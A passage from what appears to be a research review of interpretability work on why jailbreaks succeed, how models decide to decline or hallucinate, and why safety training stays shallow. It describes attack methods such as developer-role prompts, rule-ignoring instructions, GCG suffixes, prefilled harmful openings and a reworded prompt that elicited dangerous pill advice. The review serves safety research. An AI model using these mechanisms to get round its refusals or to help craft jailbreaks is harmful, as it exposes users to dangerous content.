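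Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the model, but their result could have a simpler explanation. Some attack methods succeeded far more often than others, so a probe could score well by recognising the method and learning how often it usually works. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if every successful jailbreak used the same mechanism.

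The researchers also used their probes to steer the models. Steering with non-linear probes, which can respond to combinations of signals, could nearly double the attack success rate or reduce it about as much as safety fine-tuning does. Linear probes, which only add up evidence along one direction, had smaller and less reliable effects. The probes evidently captured something that affects whether a model complies. But the researchers tested the steering on 100 plain harmful requests, not on jailbreaks, so the results do not show that jailbreaks succeed by changing the same thing.

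Ball and colleagues showed that a single jailbreak vector can be used to counteract several classes of jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues showed that the signs of success differ between methods. Both findings would be true if jailbreaks interfered with different early steps that all feed into the same later decision.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

The studies so far look for global explanations, which should hold across many prompts. A local explanation covers why one jailbreak worked for one request. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that local explanations are necessary because a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. They also cite a 2023 finding that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

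The LOCA method starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for the smallest set of changes to the model's activity on the jailbreak that would make the model refuse again. Each change copies one piece of activity from the original request, so LOCA is a form of patching.

The two prompts usually have different lengths, so LOCA first matches their tokens. It repeats or skips tokens from the plain request until every token in the jailbreak's instructions has a match. The special tokens at the end of both prompts are the same, so LOCA matches them directly.

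Next, it ranks the possible changes at one layer. Each candidate is a single sparse autoencoder feature at a single token. Testing every combination would take far too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each one:

d(i, v) = [gᵢ · v] × [(h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v].

Here v is the feature's direction, and the two h's are the activity at token i of the jailbreak and at its partner token in the plain request. The gradient gᵢ measures how small changes in the activity at token i would affect the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the first word of its reply to each prompt. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match.

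As an invented example, suppose adding one unit of a feature would lower the divergence by 0.4, and the plain request has two more units of it than the jailbreak. The estimated effect is −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. LOCA chooses the candidate with the most negative estimated effect.

It then patches that feature at that token, giving it the value from the plain request and leaving all other activity there unchanged. If v has a length of 1, the new activity is

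h_new = h_jailbreak − v(v · h_jailbreak) + v(v · h_plain).

After each change, LOCA runs the rest of the model and recalculates all the estimates before choosing another, because one change can alter the effect of the next. Kumar and Ahuja allowed up to 20 changes. They counted the refusal as restored when the model's most likely first token matched the first token of its original refusal.

| Model | Layer at which refusal generally returned | Average number of changes |
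|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | From layer 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | From layer 36 | 9 |

Kumar and Ahuja report an average of six changes in their abstract, but that figure is for Llama, and the other models needed more. LOCA still did much better than two earlier methods that they adapted for the task, which often failed to restore refusal after 20 changes. Those methods averaged part of the calculation over all the tokens and chose their changes in a single step. When Kumar and Ahuja made LOCA work the same way on Gemma-2, it performed worse.

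The choice of layer affects what we can learn from an explanation. LOCA generally needed fewer changes in later layers, but by then the model had done more of the computation that determines its answer. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's instructions. By the middle layers, it made more of its changes to punctuation and the special tokens at the end of the prompt. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results.

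The first token of a reply can be a misleading test of refusal. In about 10% of the Llama pairs that Kumar and Ahuja checked, the jailbreak reply and the original refusal began with the same word. One jailbreak reply opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then answered anyway. LOCA has almost nothing to correct in these cases because the first-word predictions already match. Kumar and Ahuja also had a judge assess the full replies for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA still restored refusal more often than the earlier methods.

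LOCA still worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens in the instructions at random. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can supply it. If that is right, a patch may restore refusal by adding a general sign of harm rather than by undoing what the jailbreak did at that particular token. LOCA would then be good for finding small repairs but less reliable for explaining how the jailbreak worked.

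Kumar and Ahuja examine in detail a jailbreak that told Llama to act in a privileged developer role and asked about acquiring firearms illegally. At layer 11, LOCA needed only to strengthen a feature that is normally active after harmful requests and weaken one that is normally active after requests to write code. The researchers conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming task. Their account covers both sides of the dispute.

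The explanation was much less clear at layer 3 of the same model, where LOCA needed five changes to restore refusal. One feature had no recognisable meaning. Others were most active on text about website cookies or chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely but instead restored it. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

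### Comparing whole graphs

LOCA compares two versions of the same request, so it avoids the mismatched subjects in Wagle and colleagues' paired graphs. Their study has several other problems that limit its usefulness here.

Path rerouting, the measure that predicted success, is the average change in the strength of the harmless prompt's 20 strongest paths. None of the other three measures, including the overall difference between the graphs, had a statistically significant correlation with success.

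In Wagle and colleagues' study, all four successful attacks moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. The 16 attempts that used more direct methods, such as role-play or instructions to ignore the rules, all failed, so the study can't show whether different kinds of successful jailbreak work the same way. Among the 11 prompts that changed topic gradually, rerouting perfectly separated the successes from the failures, but the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing the results.

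The main correlation also depends on which layers the graphs include. It was 0.46 (p = 0.01) in the original analysis, which covered only the first six of Llama-2-7B-chat's 32 layers, but fell to 0.21 (p = 0.26) when the researchers included the first 16. They attribute the drop to poor transcoders in layer 3 and layers 5 to 10. That explanation also casts doubt on the original result, because the original analysis included layers 3 and 5, where the transcoders accounted for only 21% and 44% of the variation they were supposed to reproduce.

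Wagle and colleagues then ran the analysis on 500 more pairs, this time pairing prompts on unrelated topics. Rerouting was exactly zero for every pair, although 42 of the attacks succeeded. The two graphs in each pair had almost no features in common, so there were no shared paths to compare. The larger test shows that the measure works only for closely matched prompts, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the original correlation.

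Another test compared the reconstructed model's predictions with the original's. With error nodes included, the predictions were almost identical (average KL divergence of 0.0014), which is what error nodes are meant to ensure. Without them, the divergence was 46.96, so the interpretable features alone came nowhere near reproducing the model.

All four of Wagle and colleagues' repairs failed, and all their jailbreak experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, although their abstract says that targeted interventions improve robustness and that the experiments cover multiple models. The features that each repair removed made up only about 15% of the new activity, which is another reason to doubt that the failures show jailbreaks depend on many pathways.

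### Removing a circuit

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, had more success at restoring refusals in the same model. They studied jailbreaks that add an automatically generated string to the end of a harmful request. They used 100 of these prompts to identify a set of connections that could reproduce the start of the model's compliant answers, such as "Sure, here is". They removed those connections while the model produced its first token and let the intact model write the rest.

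After this change, the model refused 80% of the jailbreaks on a general set of harmful requests and 48% on a set about hacking and theft. These figures come from the best version of the circuit, which the researchers found using the first three tokens of each answer. When they used only the first token, the refusal rates were 54% and 36%.

For comparison, replacing just the first token of the reply with a random one made the model refuse 30% of the general requests and 28% of those about hacking and theft. Some of these jailbreaks evidently depended on the model starting its reply with the right word, as we'd expect from Qi and colleagues' work on the first few tokens of a reply. The circuit also contributed, but less than the 80% figure suggests.

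The circuit is also far too large for a person to follow, with about 80,000 connections, or 5% of the model's roughly 1.6 million. When the researchers removed it, the model often began its replies with the same repeated tokens, and it wrote nonsense if they left the circuit out for the whole reply. They did not test the model on ordinary tasks without the circuit. The removal may have made "Sure" less likely partly by damaging the model, and removing a random circuit of the same size would have helped check this.

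### Testing for a shared mechanism

These experiments suggest that jailbreaks cause the same failure in several different ways. The evidence is still limited, because most of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the strongest experiments usually cover only one part of the process.

Yin and colleagues made the model comply with a plain request by suppressing activity, so they identified something that can cause the failure. Kumar and Ahuja identified something that can repair it, because changing the activity on a jailbreak made the model refuse. A better explanation would involve a single component that can both cause the failure and repair it. Both teams worked with Llama 3 models of about 8 billion parameters, but neither tested whether LOCA's changes reactivate the heads that jailbreaks weaken.

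To find out whether jailbreaks share a mechanism, researchers would also need to test each explanation on other types of jailbreak. Ball and colleagues did this with a steering vector, but a steering vector is too imprecise to show whether the jailbreaks it stops work the same way. LOCA could test this more precisely. Kumar and Ahuja already use the jailbreaks that Kirch and colleagues collected, which apply 35 methods to the same 300 requests. They could check whether jailbreaks made with the same method need the same features restored, and whether restoring those features also stops jailbreaks made with other methods. So far, they have published a feature-by-feature explanation of only one jailbreak.

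## Why does a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance?

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study both jailbreaks and hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a circuit that makes the model decline questions by default, and features that switch this circuit off.

### Declining by default

Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball". It doesn't recognise the name, but a sentence like this usually ends with a sport, so it guesses one. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Fine-tuning taught it to avoid guessing when it acts as an assistant, and researchers wanted to find the circuit responsible.

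In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards apologising. These features are usually active when the assistant questions a user's premise or admits that it lacks information. Here, they received direct input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a person and an assistant, so the model seems to start out inclined to decline any question. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared, added to this tendency.

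The model declines to answer by default and answers only when something turns off its "can't answer" features, which Anthropic calls counter-intuitive. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". In the graph for that prompt, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

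The circuit should fail when a name is familiar enough to turn off the default refusal but the model can't supply the fact. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely example by asking the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

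None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers then changed these features in all four cases.

| Question | Normal reply | Change to the "known" features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Increased | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
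| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Reduced | Sometimes expresses doubt, with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Increased | Invents a paper |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | Reduced | Eventually declines |

The last two rows are the most informative because their questions differ only in the name. Increasing the features made the model invent an answer where it had declined, and reducing them made it decline where it had invented one.

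A made-up example shows why weak activity could be enough. Suppose the conversation format adds 5 points in favour of declining, and the question adds 3 in favour of answering. Jordan's features subtract 5 points from declining, so the model answers. If Karpathy's features subtract only 3, declining has 2 points left, fewer than the 3 for answering, so the model still answers.

Anthropic describes these misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That description doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example. The model named a plausible paper from the right field, so it evidently associated his name with deep learning. It may also have learned the title of a paper he did write but failed to recall it.

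Some results did not fit the proposed circuit. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Familiarity features in Gemma

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the base models, which had not been fine-tuned for chat, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and they discarded the rest.

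They then examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name and gave each feature a score:

separation score = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it).

A feature that was active for 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that worked for more than one kind of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types and selected the feature whose lowest score was highest. They did the same in reverse for unknown entities. In the 2B model, the "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature responded to the correct names.

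Next, they tested whether the features could control the chat version of the model. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of information. Increasing the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Permanently preventing the model from writing in that feature's direction made it decline far less often. Increasing the "known" feature had a slight effect, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

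The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they affected behaviour that the chat model learned in fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing recognition mechanism. This interpretation fits the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which guesses when it continues plain text but declines to answer in conversation.

They also found an effect that the Claude graphs could not show because those graphs held attention fixed. Some attention heads in Gemma move facts from the position of a name to the position where the model will answer. These heads attended less to unknown names. Increasing the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, so the feature both encourages the model to decline and interferes with recalling facts.

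Activating the "unknown" feature could make Gemma refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player, but activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse. The strength of the intervention may matter, since Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the residual stream. The "known answer" features for Michael Jordan may also have continued to inhibit Claude's default refusal.

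### Models that recognise names but never decline

Recognising a name helps a model avoid hallucinations only if the model acts on that recognition. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this by asking four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. A probe reading the models' activity before they answered could separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones equally well, so the models weren't simply reacting to odd-looking names.

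The answers were much less reliable. Under the more lenient of two marking schemes, the smallest model answered acceptably all five times for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 33. Across all 2,520 responses about the three groups, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), covered twelve models from four families. In the largest model of each family, a probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. (AUROC measures how well a detector ranks one kind of case above another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Of these four models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer, while Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never did in 1,600 answers each.

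In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka found a direction that separated familiar athletes from unfamiliar ones and steered the model along it. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often garbled the text. The direction can therefore control whether Gemma declines, but the steering acted at every token of the reply, so the experiment doesn't establish that familiarity normally controls whether the model declines.

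Gemma's refusals suggest that other factors matter too. It declined to answer 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities.

The signal also carried over between languages. Probes trained on Polish questions kept 96–101% of their original score on English questions about the same entities. This was an easy test, since the names did not change. With names not seen in training, probes on the Polish models kept 98–100% of their score, and probes on two Gemma-4 models kept 74–93%.

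### Crossing names with facts

If familiarity with a name turns off the model's default of declining to answer, the model should be likely to invent an answer when it recognizes a name but has not learned the fact in question. Researchers could test this by combining familiar and unfamiliar names with facts the model has and has not learned.

| | The model has learned the fact | The model has not learned the fact |
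|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Answers correctly | Invents an answer |
| **Unfamiliar name** | Declines, although it could answer | Declines |

The main prediction concerns the right-hand column. Among facts the model lacks, we can calculate

invention rate = invented answers ÷ (invented answers + admissions of ignorance),

and this should be higher for familiar names. The bottom-left cell is harder to fill, because a model that has learned a fact about someone has usually seen the name. It would still be a useful check, since the circuit could make a model decline a question that it is able to answer.

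Nobody appears to have published the full test. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026) describes a method for part of it, which is to replace the real entity in a factual question with a fictional one of the same type and keep every other word the same. The missing part is to keep the name the same and change the fact the question asks about.

*HalluHard* (2026) comes close to testing this prediction in a small experiment on recent models. The researchers used the same question templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but little-known ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline when the item was invented and to make up answers when it was real. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data and invented ones leave none. This fits the prediction if a faint trace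 is enough to turn off the default, but they did not look inside the models to check.

In Brzezinka's steering experiment, before any steering, Gemma-4-12B declined 81% of questions about obscure real athletes and 64% of those about invented ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if faint familiarity led models to invent answers, though with 42 athletes in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

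The best evidence on familiar names comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted the errors by whether the model had relied on the subject. To test this, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the final token and measured how much the prediction changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one if it changed less. Completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city with real ties to Obama, would be an associated hallucination.

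For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. The model was wrong far more often about unfamiliar subjects, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction. An unfinished sentence gives a model little opportunity to decline, as the pickleball example shows, so these figures can't be used to calculate the invention rate.

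Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to decline in one category of error while still giving its correct answers. It learned to decline 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones. So teaching the model to admit ignorance is much harder when it draws on real associations with a subject. This is close to what we would expect from the circuit, although they sorted errors by how much the model relied on the name, not by whether its familiarity features were active.

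A model can also treat a made-up name as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models label texts about public figures, included made-up names as a control. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of these names. A proper test would therefore have to measure how familiar each name is to the model rather than infer it from whether the person exists.

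Fame alone probably doesn't determine which wrong answer a model gives. In a set of questions about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. The researchers attribute the errors to more specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and an institution or award. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that about 40–70% of the wrong entities models produced were more popular than the right ones. That range includes 50%, so it is weak evidence of a general preference for famous names.

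### What training rewards

Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts from training, not from features: most benchmarks reward guessing. To see how a penalty for wrong answers would change this, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and the model has a probability p of being right. A guess then has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p),

which is better than the zero for declining only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing benchmarks score answers, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

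Human ratings can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning, learn this preference from the ratings.

This account explains why models learn to guess, and the circuit explains how a model decides whether to guess on a particular question. The two explanations are compatible, and some experiments can't distinguish between them. *HalluHard* explains its result partly by incentives, since a guess about a real but obscure paper has some chance of being right. The Batkin intervention separates the two better. Activating the "known answer" features made the model guess, although it had no new information about Batkin and its guess was no more likely to be right. The features therefore affect whether the model answers, independently of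 its chance of being right. Incentives could still explain why training produced features that turn off the default so readily.

Models differ a lot in how often they decline, as we would expect if training determines how strong the default is. In *HalluLens* (2025), Llama-3.1-405B accepted non-existent entities as real in about 2% of cases on one test, while two Mistral models did so in more than 75%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models generally declined more often for less recognised people, but some always produced a confident biography.

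*Jais 3* (2026) reports how often language models abstain when they fail to give a correct answer. The Jais 3 models, an Arabic-centred family released in November 2026, usually abstained, while most of the open models and two of the three frontier models in the comparison guessed almost every time. We therefore shouldn't assume that other models, even recent ones, share Claude 3.5 Haiku's strong default of abstaining.

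### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of hallucination without starting from names. In *H-Neurons*, they trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activity whether an answer to a trivia question was right. They forced it to use as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than 0.1% of them in each of six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. The classifier's accuracy on trivia questions was 70–84%, compared with 56–68% using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

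The classifiers also worked on questions about non-existent things in most of the models, with 96.7% accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy was only 43.1%, worse than with random neurons, so the generalisation that Gao and colleagues call "robust" did not hold for every model.

When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, abandon correct answers under pressure and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth or safety. This would link hallucinations to jailbreaks more directly than the comparison of their behaviour does. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so they probably developed in pretraining.

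Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of this work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. As in the original work, the neurons they found predicted hallucinations, with AUROCs for Gemma ranging from 0.63 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones. They made the task easier by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

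Changing the neurons had little effect. Switching them off in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role, but the difference from the random neurons is only one percentage point, and removing neurons that cause hallucinations should make a model more accurate. The drop could have come from counting refusals as wrong answers, or from keeping every neuron the classifier used, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those that pointed towards hallucination.

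They also showed that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave a noticeably different list each time, and no neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets. A small group of neurons can therefore predict hallucinations without being where the hallucinations originate.

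### What internal detectors pick up

A detector can also do well by recognising something other than falsehood. Cheang and colleagues found that detectors based on Llama's internal activity identified unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69, which is close to guessing at the lower end. These errors looked much like correct answers inside the model because it had used the same recall process for both. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true.

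Brzezinka's results also support this. The familiarity probe distinguished real names from invented ones better than every other method, but it was less consistent than semantic entropy at predicting wrong answers about real entities. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. It had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81 on this task across the four models, but the model has to answer five times first.

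Models may have a separate signal for whether they can answer a particular question. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than right ones (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something was unknown or undisclosed. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) had Qwen2.5 models judge whether they knew an answer, and found that the activity that mattered most for this judgement was about two-thirds of the way through the layers. An earlier study of other models had located factual recall about one-third of the way through. If models assess their knowledge after trying to recall a fact, they could in principle catch the Karpathy error even though the name is familiar.

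### Hallucinations that the circuit does not cover

The name circuit applies to short questions about a person or thing, where the model should decline to answer because it lacks the fact. Many hallucinations are of other kinds.

Sometimes the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models could sometimes recognise the right answer to a reversed question in a multiple-choice test when they could not produce it. They recalled more when allowed to reason first. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A model could avoid this kind of error either by declining to answer or by recalling the fact better.

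The wording of a question can also decide whether a model answers it correctly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates facts that a model gets wrong however the question is phrased from those it gets right under at least one rewording. For the median question in the second group, a Gemma model answered only about 17% of the rewordings correctly, and a Llama model 13%. Rewording a question leaves the name just as familiar, so familiarity can't explain the difference. This sensitivity to wording also makes the two-by-two test harder to run, because one wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a fact.

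Even a model that declines to answer can invent things. *PhantomBench* (2026) examined 64 replies in which models had abstained from answering questions about non-existent concepts. Eleven of the replies (17.2%) contained false information about related concepts. In those replies, the default of declining stopped the model from claiming to know the non-existent concept, but not from making other false claims.

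In longer conversations, models can repeat their own mistakes. In *HalluHard*, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. By then, the false reference was part of the model's input, so the model could copy it without recalling anything.

Models also misreport real sources. On research questions, web search cut the rate of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell by a much smaller proportion, from 73.8% to 51.6%. *HalluHard* attributes part of the problem to papers that the models found but could not open as PDFs. A circuit that checks whether a name is familiar would not prevent these errors, because the paper is real and the reference to it is correct.

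## Which gaps in safety training do these methods reveal?

A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a model's trained caution fails for an identifiable internal reason. For example, a familiar name can suppress a model's tendency to admit that it doesn't know something. A single successful jailbreak doesn't establish a blind spot, because it might work for reasons peculiar to that prompt, and even a collection of them isn't enough if nobody knows what they have in common inside the model.

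Researchers have found most gaps in safety training through ordinary testing, then used interpretability to look for the cause. One exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of harmless questions containing a spelled-out word, which Chen and Lindsey noticed only because an attribution graph led them to check. Explaining a known failure is easier than finding an unknown one, but a good explanation can still show developers what to change in training.

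### Dangerous advice about pills

In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used an automated search to find a prompt that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous medical advice 5.5% of the time. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice on their diet, then says that they are in a hurry and have forgotten which of their leftover pills to take next. The team also tested 150 partly reworded variants with a similar meaning, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 88.5%.

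These tests showed that the wording mattered a great deal, but not why. Arora and colleagues looked for the reason using ADAG, their automatic pipeline for grouping and labelling neurons. They traced a circuit for every variant, starting from the last token before the model's reply, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Then, on the original prompt, they set each group's activity to zero or doubled it, and sampled 50 replies each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply gave harmful advice and whether it was coherent. With no intervention, 28% of the replies were harmful and 5% were incoherent.

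| Automatic label of the group | Harmful when silenced | Harmful when doubled | Incoherent when silenced | Incoherent when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |

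The first group has only 13 neurons and responds to the word "pills". Silencing it raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%, so it normally supports caution. The second group responds to "ridiculous" and has the opposite effect. Doubling its activity made the model give harmful advice 90% of the time, even though the complaint was about diet advice and had no bearing on which pill was safe.

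The same two groups help explain the differences between the variants. Variants succeeded less often when the "pills" group contributed more (correlation −0.70) and more often when the "ridiculous" group contributed more (0.71). Each correlation corresponds to about half the variation in success rates.

Silencing the "pills" group also made more replies incoherent, but that can't account for the result. Even if the judge had called every incoherent reply harmful, at least 67% of replies would have been both harmful and coherent. The judge is a bigger concern, because Chowdhury and colleagues measured a success rate of 5.5% for the same prompt, against 28% here, using a different judge model and different instructions. The rates here are therefore best compared with one another, not taken as estimates of how often the model would harm a real user.

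The remaining groups are harder to interpret. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a source of caution, and it contributed more to the variants that failed, but silencing it eliminated harmful advice. The label and the correlation alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. Doubling the "pills" group lowered the harmful rate only from 28% to 20%, which could easily be chance with 50 replies. Silencing "Urgent medication reminders" also eliminated harmful advice, but Arora and colleagues think this group handles instruction-following in general, so silencing it may not have made the model any more cautious.

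The result suggests training the model on the same medical question in many irrelevant framings, such as complaints, flattery and haste, always with the same careful answer. Arora and colleagues have not tested this, and they studied only variants of one prompt. The case for calling the effect a blind spot would be stronger if "ridiculous" also weakened the model's caution about other dangerous subjects.

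### Caution that ends with the opening words

The tendency of safety training to act mainly on the first few tokens is much better established. Qi and colleagues explained in 2024 how it could arise. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful reply to a request x, the probability of the whole reply is

P(reply | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of reply | x, h₁).

Training can bring this close to zero by making the first factor tiny and leaving the second close to 1.

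Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. Human-written example replies rarely contain a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

This work explained a weakness that attackers were already exploiting by writing the start of a model's reply. It relied on output probabilities, not on features or circuits, but it suggested a specific change in training, which Qi and colleagues tried. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of refusing a harmful request, many of which switched to a refusal after the reply had begun to comply. They also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Before this training, the model continued a harmful answer 42–57% of the time when given its first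 5 to 40 tokens. Afterwards, it did so 3–5% of the time.

The same training helped less against GCG, which automatically searches for strings to add to a request. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The strings it finds probably exploit other weaknesses as well.

Shallow caution is also easy to lose in later training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data to summarise conversations, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Penalising changes to the first five tokens of its replies kept the figure to 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a related method that constrains safety-related tokens during training. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to classify news on data mixed with harmful examples, this method kept harmful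 responses below 3% on three safety tests. Adding 500 safe examples to the data instead left the rates at about 16%, 46% and 85%. Both methods protect the caution a model already has but do not extend it to the rest of the reply.

Other recent work tries to extend the effect of safety training further into the output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training models in stages on pairs of better and worse replies. Averaged across three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with the standard method to 9.0. The models also resisted supplied openings better. In *ShallowDefend*, the model assesses the request before it commits to a decision. The effect of safety training then spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades again. The effect is still concentrated in one part of the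 output, but the model has examined the request by then.

Partway through a harmful reply, a model may already have the information it needs to stop. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies. Activity at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as replies grew longer. The signal was much weaker at ordinary tokens. This fits the late recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for danger were active before the model began to refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow caution to the influence of a model's earlier words on its later ones, and recommends training that links recognition of harm to recovery at any point in the reply. The recovery examples from 2024 are a simple version of this training.

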